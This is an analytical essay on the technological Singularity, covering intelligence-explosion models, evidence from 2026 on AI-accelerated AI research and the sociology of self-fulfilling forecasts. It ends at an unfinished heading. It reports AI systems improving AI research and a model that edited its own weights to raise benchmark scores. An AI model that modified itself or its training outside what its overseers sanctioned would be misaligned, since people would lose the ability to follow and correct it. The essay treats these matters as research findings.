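# The Singularity as a Cultural Expectation and as a Technical Prediction: How a Disputed Future Shapes Institutions Before It Arrives

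## What the Singularity means as a prediction and as an expectation

The technological Singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or control. In most accounts, it results from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines at an accelerating pace. In this sense, the Singularity is a prediction about technology that will turn out true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

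People also expect the Singularity, and they act on that expectation long before the predicted date. Companies build data centres and governments draft rules partly because they believe something like it is coming, or that their rivals believe so. Heavy spending on AI can therefore look like evidence that the Singularity is near when it may only be evidence that investors think it is.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

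The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual description fails. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to thought. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

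I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The weak point is "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the next step will take. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

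Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the name in 1983 and wrote its best-known statement, "The Coming Technological Singularity", for NASA in 1993. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper: steady acceleration of technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and competition, since whoever gets there first gains so much that nobody will hold back. Competition depends on how people behave, so it can start as soon as they expect superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field). Vinge also stressed that there is a horizon, because nobody can describe what comes after such minds exist, just as a novelist cannot write a convincing character far cleverer than the novelist. He said he would be surprised if such minds first appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

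The version with dates comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity, which Kurzweil defines as the merger of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. Kurzweil repeated both dates in 2024. The argument starts from computer chips but does not assume that chips will improve forever. It holds that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. As one technology levels off, another takes over and improves faster, so the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the Big Bang, which makes it a philosophy of history, as critics have said.

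The word "Singularity" covers three claims: that technological change as a whole speeds up, that humans cannot foresee events beyond some point, and that machines will improve themselves. These claims are easy to separate. An acceleration curve that begins at the Big Bang can't depend on self-improving machines, and Kurzweil's confident account of life after 2045 is hard to reconcile with Vinge's prediction horizon, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Good's intelligence explosion could follow decades of stagnation, once somebody built the right machine. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself might be enough to make the future unforeseeable to humans.

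Confusion about what the Singularity means still causes problems. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both announced that it had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that neither had defined the term. He then went through the available meanings and argued that none had been met, because people have not merged with machines, they can still switch the systems off, and no system outdoes the best humans at everything. Some of these points are disputable, especially the one about control, but his complaint about definitions holds either way.

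### The growth equation

Self-improvement is the one of these claims that goes neatly into mathematics:

dA/dt = k · A^m

Here A is capability, t is time in years, k sets the basic pace, and m measures how strongly capability drives its own growth. Every case starts with A = 1 and k = 0.1, so growth begins at 10% a year. Only m differs between cases.

With m = 1 the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A = e^(0.1t). Capability doubles every 6.9 years indefinitely and reaches about 2.7 at year 10. With m = 0.5 the solution is A = (1 + 0.05t)², which gives 2.25 at year 10. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first taking 8.3 years and the second 11.7. With m = 2 the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit inside a decade. At year 10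 the denominator reaches zero and A has no finite value, which mathematicians call a singularity.

| Year | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so if the curve goes to infinity at year 10, some limit missing from the equation must take over before then. The interesting question is how far capability has climbed when that happens.

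The first row of the table shows that the three worlds are nearly indistinguishable after one year, so we can't tell from early data which one we are in. Capability diverges in finite time whenever m is greater than 1, but the divergence can be far off. With m = 1.1 it comes at year 100, and at year 10 capability has reached only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. Capability also has no natural unit, so any claim about m is partly a claim about the scale used to measure capability. If we plot the logarithm of A instead of A, for example, the m = 1 curve becomes a straight line.

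By writing "unquestionably," Good in effect claimed that m exceeds 1 once machines do the designing. Most of the technical dispute is about whether m does exceed 1, and about bottlenecks that the equation leaves out.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is diminishing returns. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding a natural system such as the brain requires more specialised knowledge than the last, so progress slows. Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complicated than this implies, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes and much of the brain's structure is repetition. That is a reasonable argument about how much design there is to find, but it is less informative about how hard it will be to find.

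The philosopher David Thorstad generalises the worry in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion requires sustained accelerating growth, that this is an extraordinary claim, and that the record of research is evidence against it. The standard example is from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

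Growth economists have a way of writing this down that shows where the two sides part. They split the process into research effort L and the existing stock of knowledge A:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

The constant δ sets the pace, φ captures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, and λ captures how much effort is wasted when researchers crowd onto the same problem. As long as the researchers are human, L grows slowly, and the 18-fold figure suggests that φ is well below 1. But if AI systems do the research, L rises along with A, and if the two are proportional, m becomes λ + φ. If φ is 0.3, for example, a λ of 0.5 makes m 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time, while a λ of 0.8 makes m 1.1 and growth eventually becomes explosive, as Good predicted. Both sides can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still disagree about whether the supply of AI researchers,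 which can be copied, would grow fast enough to compensate. The chip record can't settle that question because it reflects the work of human researchers.

Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are built so that a fixed gap in points means a fixed ratio of odds, so a linear rise in rating is exponential when measured in odds. Defenders of the explosion also reply that it doesn't need to last. A few quick doublings, starting near human level, could leave people far behind before progress stalled. The same reply applies to the computer scientist Jeff Hawkins, who argued that computers have a maximum size and speed and that self-improvement would only get us to the same place a bit sooner. If that limit is far above human ability, machines could still far surpass people before reaching it.

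Bottlenecks are the more practical objection. Testing an idea in machine learning means training a model, which takes chips and time, and a million artificial researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting. If machines do 80% of the work instantly and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole job goes only five times faster. A twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work roughly doubles the overall pace. The reply is that researchers, including artificial ones, can work on the bottleneck by finding methods that need less computing or by learning more from small experiments. Whether they would succeed is an empirical question.

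Fisher and Severini doubt that technical evidence can support the argument this far. They attribute disagreement over whether AI will transform society to prior beliefs about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and the shape of technological history. They note that technical expertise gives no special authority on any of these. That was a fair description in January 2025, but the shape of technological progress has since become at least partly measurable because AI has started doing some of the research.

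### AI research by AI in late 2026

The laboratories' own figures are large and need discounting. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In July 2026, OpenAI began reporting scores on an "RSI Index", short for recursive self-improvement, the current term for AI improving AI. The index covers work such as repairing research systems and running machine-learning experiments, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Zhao Zhimin, writing in Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the field, warns against taking the score to mean that recursive self-improvement is 57.9% complete. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their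 weights, and the index measures whether a model can take part in research, not whether an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could well be nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is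 Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports figures from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. Staff said in a survey that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated that as very weak evidence. METR also says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".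 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. That may be true, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

Even if the doubling is right, it doesn't settle the value of m, because it fits two explanations. If better models raise the pace of progress and the faster pace yields better models, m is above 1 and the slope should steepen again. If AI assistance is a one-off gain, like a good new tool, then k has jumped and growth continues at the new rate. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once METR added newer internal models, which favours the first explanation, but that change is well within the error. METR saw no significant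 bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the result. The commentator Zvi is much more confident in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

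However, AI systems have had limited success in tests where they do a whole piece of research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to find a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. This is an early result based on comparison with a single human method, so it could soon be out of date. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Clune (2026) presents a system called The AI Scientist as the strongest demonstration so far. It produced a paper that passed first-round review at a workshop of a major conference, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

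An experiment from November 2026 showed self-improvement in the ordinary sense, but without the compounding gains that make up an intelligence explosion. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that edited some of them directly and raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began again from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

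These findings are more compatible than the dispute over them suggests. METR heard that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting human researchers, with signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. An AI assistant can double a laboratory's pace and still fail when working alone on an open question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes much the same view of the present. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports him saying on 30 November 2026 that no current model can produce the next one unless people take part and follow what it is doing, but that this may change soon.

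### Fast capability, slower effects

A steep curve for A does not determine what happens outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they hold that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capability.

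Kapoor and colleagues map people on two axes: how seriously they take AI's transformative power, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Those who score high on power and low on bottlenecks are technological determinists. In the map, this group includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI because they also think capability decides everything. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves where both scores are high. In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly, and the usual reply is that clinical trials take years however fast the drugs arrive. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and ask what would make trials faster.

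This builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, as a technology with enormous effects that human institutions still govern. They want to measure recursive self-improvement, not dismiss it. They suspect that most existing measures overstate AI's abilities, because AI does far better where success is easy to verify than on open-ended problems. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

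A determinist can answer that a sufficiently capable system would work on the bottlenecks too, by designing better trials or persuading regulators. The disagreement is then over whether institutions are another problem for intelligence to solve, or whether they depend on consent, trust and elapsed time, which intelligence can't simply produce. The growth equation doesn't settle this because it has no term for anyone outside the loop. On the evidence so far, the bottleneck view seems the better guide to the next few years, since hospitals and ministries change more slowly than benchmark scores. It is a much weaker guide to what would follow if m turned out to be above 1.

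### Forecast, narrative, expectation and social fact

People argue past one another about the Singularity partly because the same words can express different kinds of thing, including forecasts and narratives. A forecast states an outcome, a date or probability, and a way to show it wrong. Kurzweil's claim that there will be a human-level machine by 2029 would be a forecast if there were an agreed test for human level. A narrative is a story linking past, present and future that gives events a meaning and people a role, such as Kurzweil's account of intelligence advancing from the Big Bang to 2045. A claim that belongs to a narrative may still be true.

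An expectation is a belief about the future, or about what others expect, that people act on now. Someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely may still invest because they expect other investors to think it likely. A social fact, a term from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, is a shared belief or practice that constrains individuals whether or not they accept it. Money is the usual example, since someone who thinks banknotes are only paper still has to pay the rent with them.

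One sentence from November 2026 is all four. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, and Rodriguez reports that the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring by then. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic wrote that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

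As a forecast, the sentence is only loosely dated, because its timing depends on models not yet built. But the predicted outcome is definite, and measurements like METR's could show it wrong. The sentence also carries a narrative in which today's tools lead to machines that will do the research, with Anthropic as the careful builder. It is clearly an expectation too, since the company declares a line crossed based on what it thinks is coming. An engineer there who finds the idea overblown will still have to work under the stricter security.

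## Theory: how a published forecast can change its own outcome

### Merton's bank

An expectation can change whether it comes true by changing what people do. The American sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Factory workers crowd in on Wednesday to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal makes the rumour more credible and gives the next depositor a better reason to withdraw. The queues grow through Thursday and the bank fails.

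Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Such a prophecy is hard to refute, because if a rumour makes a bank fail, whoever spread it can point to the failure as proof. Merton also gave the example of two countries that each believe war is inevitable and keep arming against each other until war comes. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. Most people now call this a self-defeating forecast. For example, if a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers may switch to it and make it busy.

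The sociologist Michael Biggs gave a stricter definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). It requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. The second condition excludes driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know they do it only because everyone else does. It would also exclude chip makers who knew that their own efforts kept Moore's law true. Many people who act on forecasts about AI also know that they are helping to bring about the future they expect. A looser definition includes them by counting a forecast as self-fulfilling whenever publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely.

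The bank run is a weaker historical example than it looks, because rumours changed what depositors did much more often than they determined which banks failed. Biggs reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance. Runs did hit sound banks. In the panic of 1893, researchers found no difference in financial health between banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened and banks that never closed. But the banks that failed for good in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic where Merton set his parable, were already weaker than the survivors. Solvent banks usually survived because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept confidence in them.

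### When a published forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Two papers published in 1954 offered a counter-argument, proposing that the forecaster allow for the public's reaction before publishing. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls.

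People react to a published forecast x, so the outcome y depends on x, which we can write as y = R(x). The forecast is correct if x = R(x), meaning that it is still true after people have read it and reacted. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

The simplest case is a straight line:

y = a + b·x

Suppose someone publishes a forecast that firms will spend x billion dollars on data centres next year, and firms actually spend y billion. They would spend a = 40 if nobody published a forecast, and each extra billion in the forecast changes actual spending by b billion, so y = a + bx. The forecast is correct when y equals x, which gives x = a/(1 − b).

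| b | How firms react | Self-consistent forecast | Spending if the forecaster publishes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They follow the forecast | 80 | 60 |
| 0 | They ignore it | 40 | 40 |
| −0.5 | They hold back, fearing a glut | about 27 | 20 |

A forecaster who ignores the reaction and publishes 40 is right only when b is zero. With b = 0.5, spending is 60 and the forecaster looks too cautious. A corrected forecast of 60 leads to spending of 70, a forecast of 70 leads to 75, and further corrections approach 80. With b = −0.5, the corrections alternate above and below about 27 and converge on it. The self-consistent forecast rises steeply as b approaches 1. At b = 0.9 it is 400, ten times what firms would have spent unprompted. At b = 1, spending always exceeds the forecast by 40, so no forecast is self-consistent unless something such as an electricity shortage caps spending.

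The straight line also assumes that publishing any number encourages more spending than silence would. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a model in which a forecast pulls the chance of an event towards itself. If the underlying chance is 40% and the pull is one half, a forecast of 80% raises the chance to 60%, but a forecast of 40% leaves it at 40%. A forecast equal to the underlying chance is therefore correct, and it is the only correct one unless the pull is total, which makes every forecast correct. The choice between these models matters for the Singularity because we don't know whether publishing a late date, such as 2080, makes investors more cautious than silence would, or whether any date encourages them to spend more.

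The same work models reversion, in which very confident forecasts undermine themselves, as when people don't bother to vote because their candidate seems certain to win. A candidate with an underlying 90% chance drops to about 64% once a forecaster publishes 90%. The self-consistent forecast, which still matches the candidate's chance after it is published, is about 78%.

The 1954 result applies to curves as well as straight lines. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal, so at least one correct public forecast exists as long as outcomes are bounded and respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that John Muth built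 on this proof in his theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts agree on average with the economist's own model, although Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of that theory.

Knowing that a correct forecast exists does little to help a forecaster find it. Palacio-Vera, in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how many people will believe it. Jordan, in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), showed that when outcomes are uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

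Sudden jumps are a more serious problem, because institutions often act on thresholds. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, and that it acts only on a published risk above 50%. Any forecast above 50% brings action, which lowers the risk to 10%, and any other forecast brings no action, which leaves it at 60%, so no published forecast can be correct. If the government's chance of acting instead rises steadily as the forecast goes from 40% to 60%, a forecast of about 46% is self-consistent, but a forecaster who adjusts by trial and error won't settle on it, because each correction overshoots by more than the last.

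There can also be several correct forecasts. Imagine 100 firms. Twenty will build data centres whatever happens, twenty never will, and sixty will build only if they expect at least half to do so. Forecasts of 20 builders and 80 builders are both correct, even though the technology is the same. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Among trackers who fully trust the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one. The main constraint is the forecaster's credibility, which makes a respected forecaster powerful.

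### Performative prediction

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of "performative prediction" in machine learning in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2023). Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. But if a video service predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. Perdomo and colleagues therefore paired each model with the data that would result from using it.

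A model can then be good in two ways. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, like a self-consistent forecast. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error after release. Companies that regularly retrain on fresh data are looking for a stable model, like the forecaster who moved from 40 to 60 to 70. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough relative to how sharply the error rises around its minimum. In the data-centre example, with the usual squared error, the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1, and each round multiplies the gap between the forecast and its stable value by b. With b = −1.5 the stable forecast is 16, but a forecaster who starts at 20 moves away from it, to 10, then 25, then 2.5.

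Stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Suppose average spending is still 40 + 0.5x, but the variance of individual outcomes is 600 − 5x because a higher forecast makes firms behave more alike. Publishing 80 is unbiased and gives an expected squared error of 200. Publishing 90 produces average spending of 85, so the forecast is 5 too high, but the variance falls to 150 and the total error is only 175. A forecaster who cares only about the score will publish 90. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because it improves accuracy by changing the world. A forecaster can also influence the outcome by choosing among several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes procedures in which incidental factors, such as the starting point, determine that choice, so that the forecaster has no reason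 to prefer one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces contain no evidence that another model would do better. A laboratory that forecasts rapid progress in AI and also builds the systems has an unusual ability to steer the outcome. The framework applies only partly to the Singularity, however, because it concerns many small predictions about individuals that companies can revise repeatedly, while the Singularity is one prediction about everybody, and forecasters won't get a second one to retrain on. The theory fits intermediate forecasts better, such as those of next year's spending or the next model's release date.

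### How a promise becomes a requirement

The mathematics takes people's reactions as given, while sociologists of expectations study where those reactions come from. Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises about technology into requirements. An engineer says that a technology could do something valuable, and colleagues and funders find this plausible enough to give it a budget and a target date. The team must then deliver what was previously only a possibility, and it can cite the target when anyone proposes cutting the project. Outsiders who see the target may conclude that they need a programme of their own.

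Van Lente studied this at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is similar in some ways, since the company took on security duties because of models it had not yet built.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped establish the study of expectations as a field. The field's main idea is that expectations are performative because they attract allies, such as investors and recruits, whose support makes the promise easier to keep but doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep it. Pollock and Williams add that some organisations, such as industry analyst firms, make a business of producing and selling expectations. Sellers can profit from a forecast long before anyone can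 check it.

The German sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Imagined Futures* (2016), doubts that such expectations are probabilities. He argues that when people cannot put meaningful odds on the future, they rely on "fictional expectations", imagined futures that help them make sense of a situation. He compares these to novels because people act as if the imagined world were real, though the expectations need not be false. Carrigan, in *The consequences of our expectations* (2019), lists the effects Beckert describes, including giving people a common focus and freeing them to try things that present evidence would not justify. If Beckert is right, there may be no number x to put into the equation. But people do put probabilities and dates on advanced AI, and some of those forecasts will soon be testable. His account fits Kurzweil's picture of life after 2045 better than it fits a claim about next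 year's models.

In *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the theory of financial options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. In 1973 economists published the Black–Scholes formula for what an option should cost. Prices in Chicago fitted it poorly at first, but moved closer to it after traders began to use it. MacKenzie calls this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, meaning that using a model makes the world more like the model. He uses counterperformativity for cases where using a model makes the world less like it. In his account, one example is portfolio insurance, a technique based on the same theory, under which investors sold as prices fell. In the crash of October 1987 that selling helped to push prices down in a way that was almost impossible under the theory, and option prices have not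 fitted the simple formula as well since.

Healy reports in *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006) that MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any formula could have made itself true if important enough people had proposed it. Traders who used a bad enough formula would have lost money and dropped it. The same limit applies to the Singularity. In the growth equation for research, expectations can raise the effort L by attracting money and people, but they cannot change φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones. A forecast of heavy investment can therefore come close to fulfilling itself, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion also depends on what the technology can do.

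Foss, in *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), calls counterperformativity suspiciously convenient, because a theory counts as performative when its predictions come true and counterperformative when they don't. The objection is fair unless there is independent evidence that people used the model and that their use changed the result, as MacKenzie tries to provide for options. *Performativity* objects that the term "performativity" blurs causing something with constituting it. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, whereas announcing a technology only causes people to do things, and that causal claim needs evidence.

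### Why institutions act on a future they doubt

A forecast can have these effects even if most people don't believe it. An institution full of sceptics might still spend money or pass laws because of it, for at least three reasons.

One reason people act on forecasts they doubt is that a small chance of a very large loss can be worth paying to avoid. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20, so spending 10 is worthwhile if it removes more than half of the risk. Likewise, a depositor with 1,000 in a bank may be 98% sure that a rumour of its failure is false, but joining the queue is still sensible if withdrawing costs only 10 in lost time and interest. If everyone reasons this way, the bank can fail even though no depositor thought the rumour was probably true. Biggs argues more generally that people act on doubtful beliefs when acting wrongly does little harm, wrongly failing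 to act is ruinous, and waiting for evidence does serious harm.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. A one-in-500,000 chance of losing 10 million also has an expected loss of 20, but nobody can tell that chance from one in five million. At one in five million the expected loss is only 2, and spending 10 would be a waste. The calculation also assumes that the spending reduces the risk. A government that funds its own AI programme as insurance against a rival's may increase the danger.

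Another reason is that rivals' beliefs may be what matters. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race to build more powerful AI. Racing costs 10, and a company that races alone recovers 6 by taking customers. A company that holds back while its rival races loses 15. The table gives each company's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| Race | −4 | −10 |

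A company does better by racing if the chance that its rival will race is above 4/9, or about 44%. If each company puts that chance at 30%, both hold back and neither loses anything. Then a famous scientist forecasts superintelligence within five years. Neither company believes the forecast, but each thinks the other might, so each raises its estimate of the chance that the other will race to 50%. Both race and both lose 10. Each can now see the other spending heavily, which looks like confidence in the technology.

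In Palacio-Vera's terms, the companies are trackers. Soros, in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, recalls that John Maynard Keynes compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which the participants try to guess who will be the most popular choice. The companies' choices depend on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone were 15 instead of 6, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and ordinary competition would explain the race without any forecast.

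Commitments can also outlast the belief behind them. A company starts a data centre that will cost 100 because it expects a return of 120. After it has spent 50, its estimate of the return falls to 60. Finishing is still better than stopping, because it costs only another 50, though the project as a whole will lose 40. Laws can persist because repealing them takes a supermajority. In a chamber of 100 members where both passing and repealing a law take 60 votes, a law passed by 60 members who expected superintelligence remains in force until only 40 still support it. Current spending and laws may therefore reflect beliefs that people no longer hold.

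### The identification problem

Spending and laws might follow the expectation, or technical progress might drive all three. Economists call the difficulty of telling such causes apart an identification problem. In the straight-line model, two different causes can produce the same spending. Firms could have been willing to spend 40 without a forecast, and a forecast of 80 led them to spend another 40, so a = 40 and b = 0.5. Or technical progress could have justified spending 80 and the forecast merely described it, so a = 80 and b = 0. In both cases the forecast is 80 and the spending is 80. To distinguish them, we would need a different forecast with the same technology. A forecast of 60 would lead to spending of 70 in the first case and 80 in the second.

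Some economists showed that a currency crisis can be purely self-fulfilling, with speculators fleeing a currency only because they expect others to flee. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) quotes Paul Krugman's reply that it will usually be very hard to distinguish crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable.

A stated belief may also be an excuse. Biggs doubts that Merton's main case, racial discrimination in American schools, was a self-fulfilling prophecy. White Americans said they denied black children a good education because they thought them less able, but Biggs suspects they were rationalising hatred and fear. His test is to consider what would happen if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Applying this test to AI means asking whether executives who stopped expecting superintelligence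 would cancel their data centres if customers kept paying for AI models. Barkett, in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), concedes that talk of inevitability may only keep a company's valuation high, but he argues that it also helps to create the authority and interests it appears to express.

It is easier to show that expectations can affect outcomes than to show that they usually do. In experiments, researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had special promise. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils scored above the median of the others on a later IQ test, where 50% would mean no effect. But Biggs reports that outside experiments teachers' expectations are mostly accurate, so most of the link between expectation and achievement comes from teachers noticing ability. Likewise, investors' expectations about AI could come true mostly because investors judge the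 technology accurately, rather than because their expectations change the outcome.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- A forecast that changes for reasons unrelated to the technology, for example because the forecaster corrects an arithmetical mistake. If spending moves with it, the expectation has an effect of its own.
- Experiments that show a forecast to randomly chosen people. These are good at isolating cause, and Biggs thinks they tend to understate it, because beliefs are hard to shift in an experiment. But a changed answer to a questionnaire is a long way from a changed budget.
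- The order of events. Money that arrives after a dramatic essay and before any new result points to expectation. Insiders often know about results before they are public, though, so this evidence can mislead.
- Organisations with access to the same AI systems but different views about the future. If only the believers build, belief matters, unless the believers also had more money or better engineers.
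- Minutes, emails and contracts in which people who privately doubt the forecast cite their rivals' plans. This would support the racing explanation, though it would take more evidence to show that the forecast had shaped those plans.
- What happens when progress disappoints. If spending continues anyway, current progress can't explain it, and commitments or a surviving belief must.
- Whether existing customers already pay enough to cover the cost. If they do, profit is a sufficient explanation, and the same goes for a law that responds to an accident that has already happened.

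## Historical comparisons: Moore's law and molecular nanotechnology

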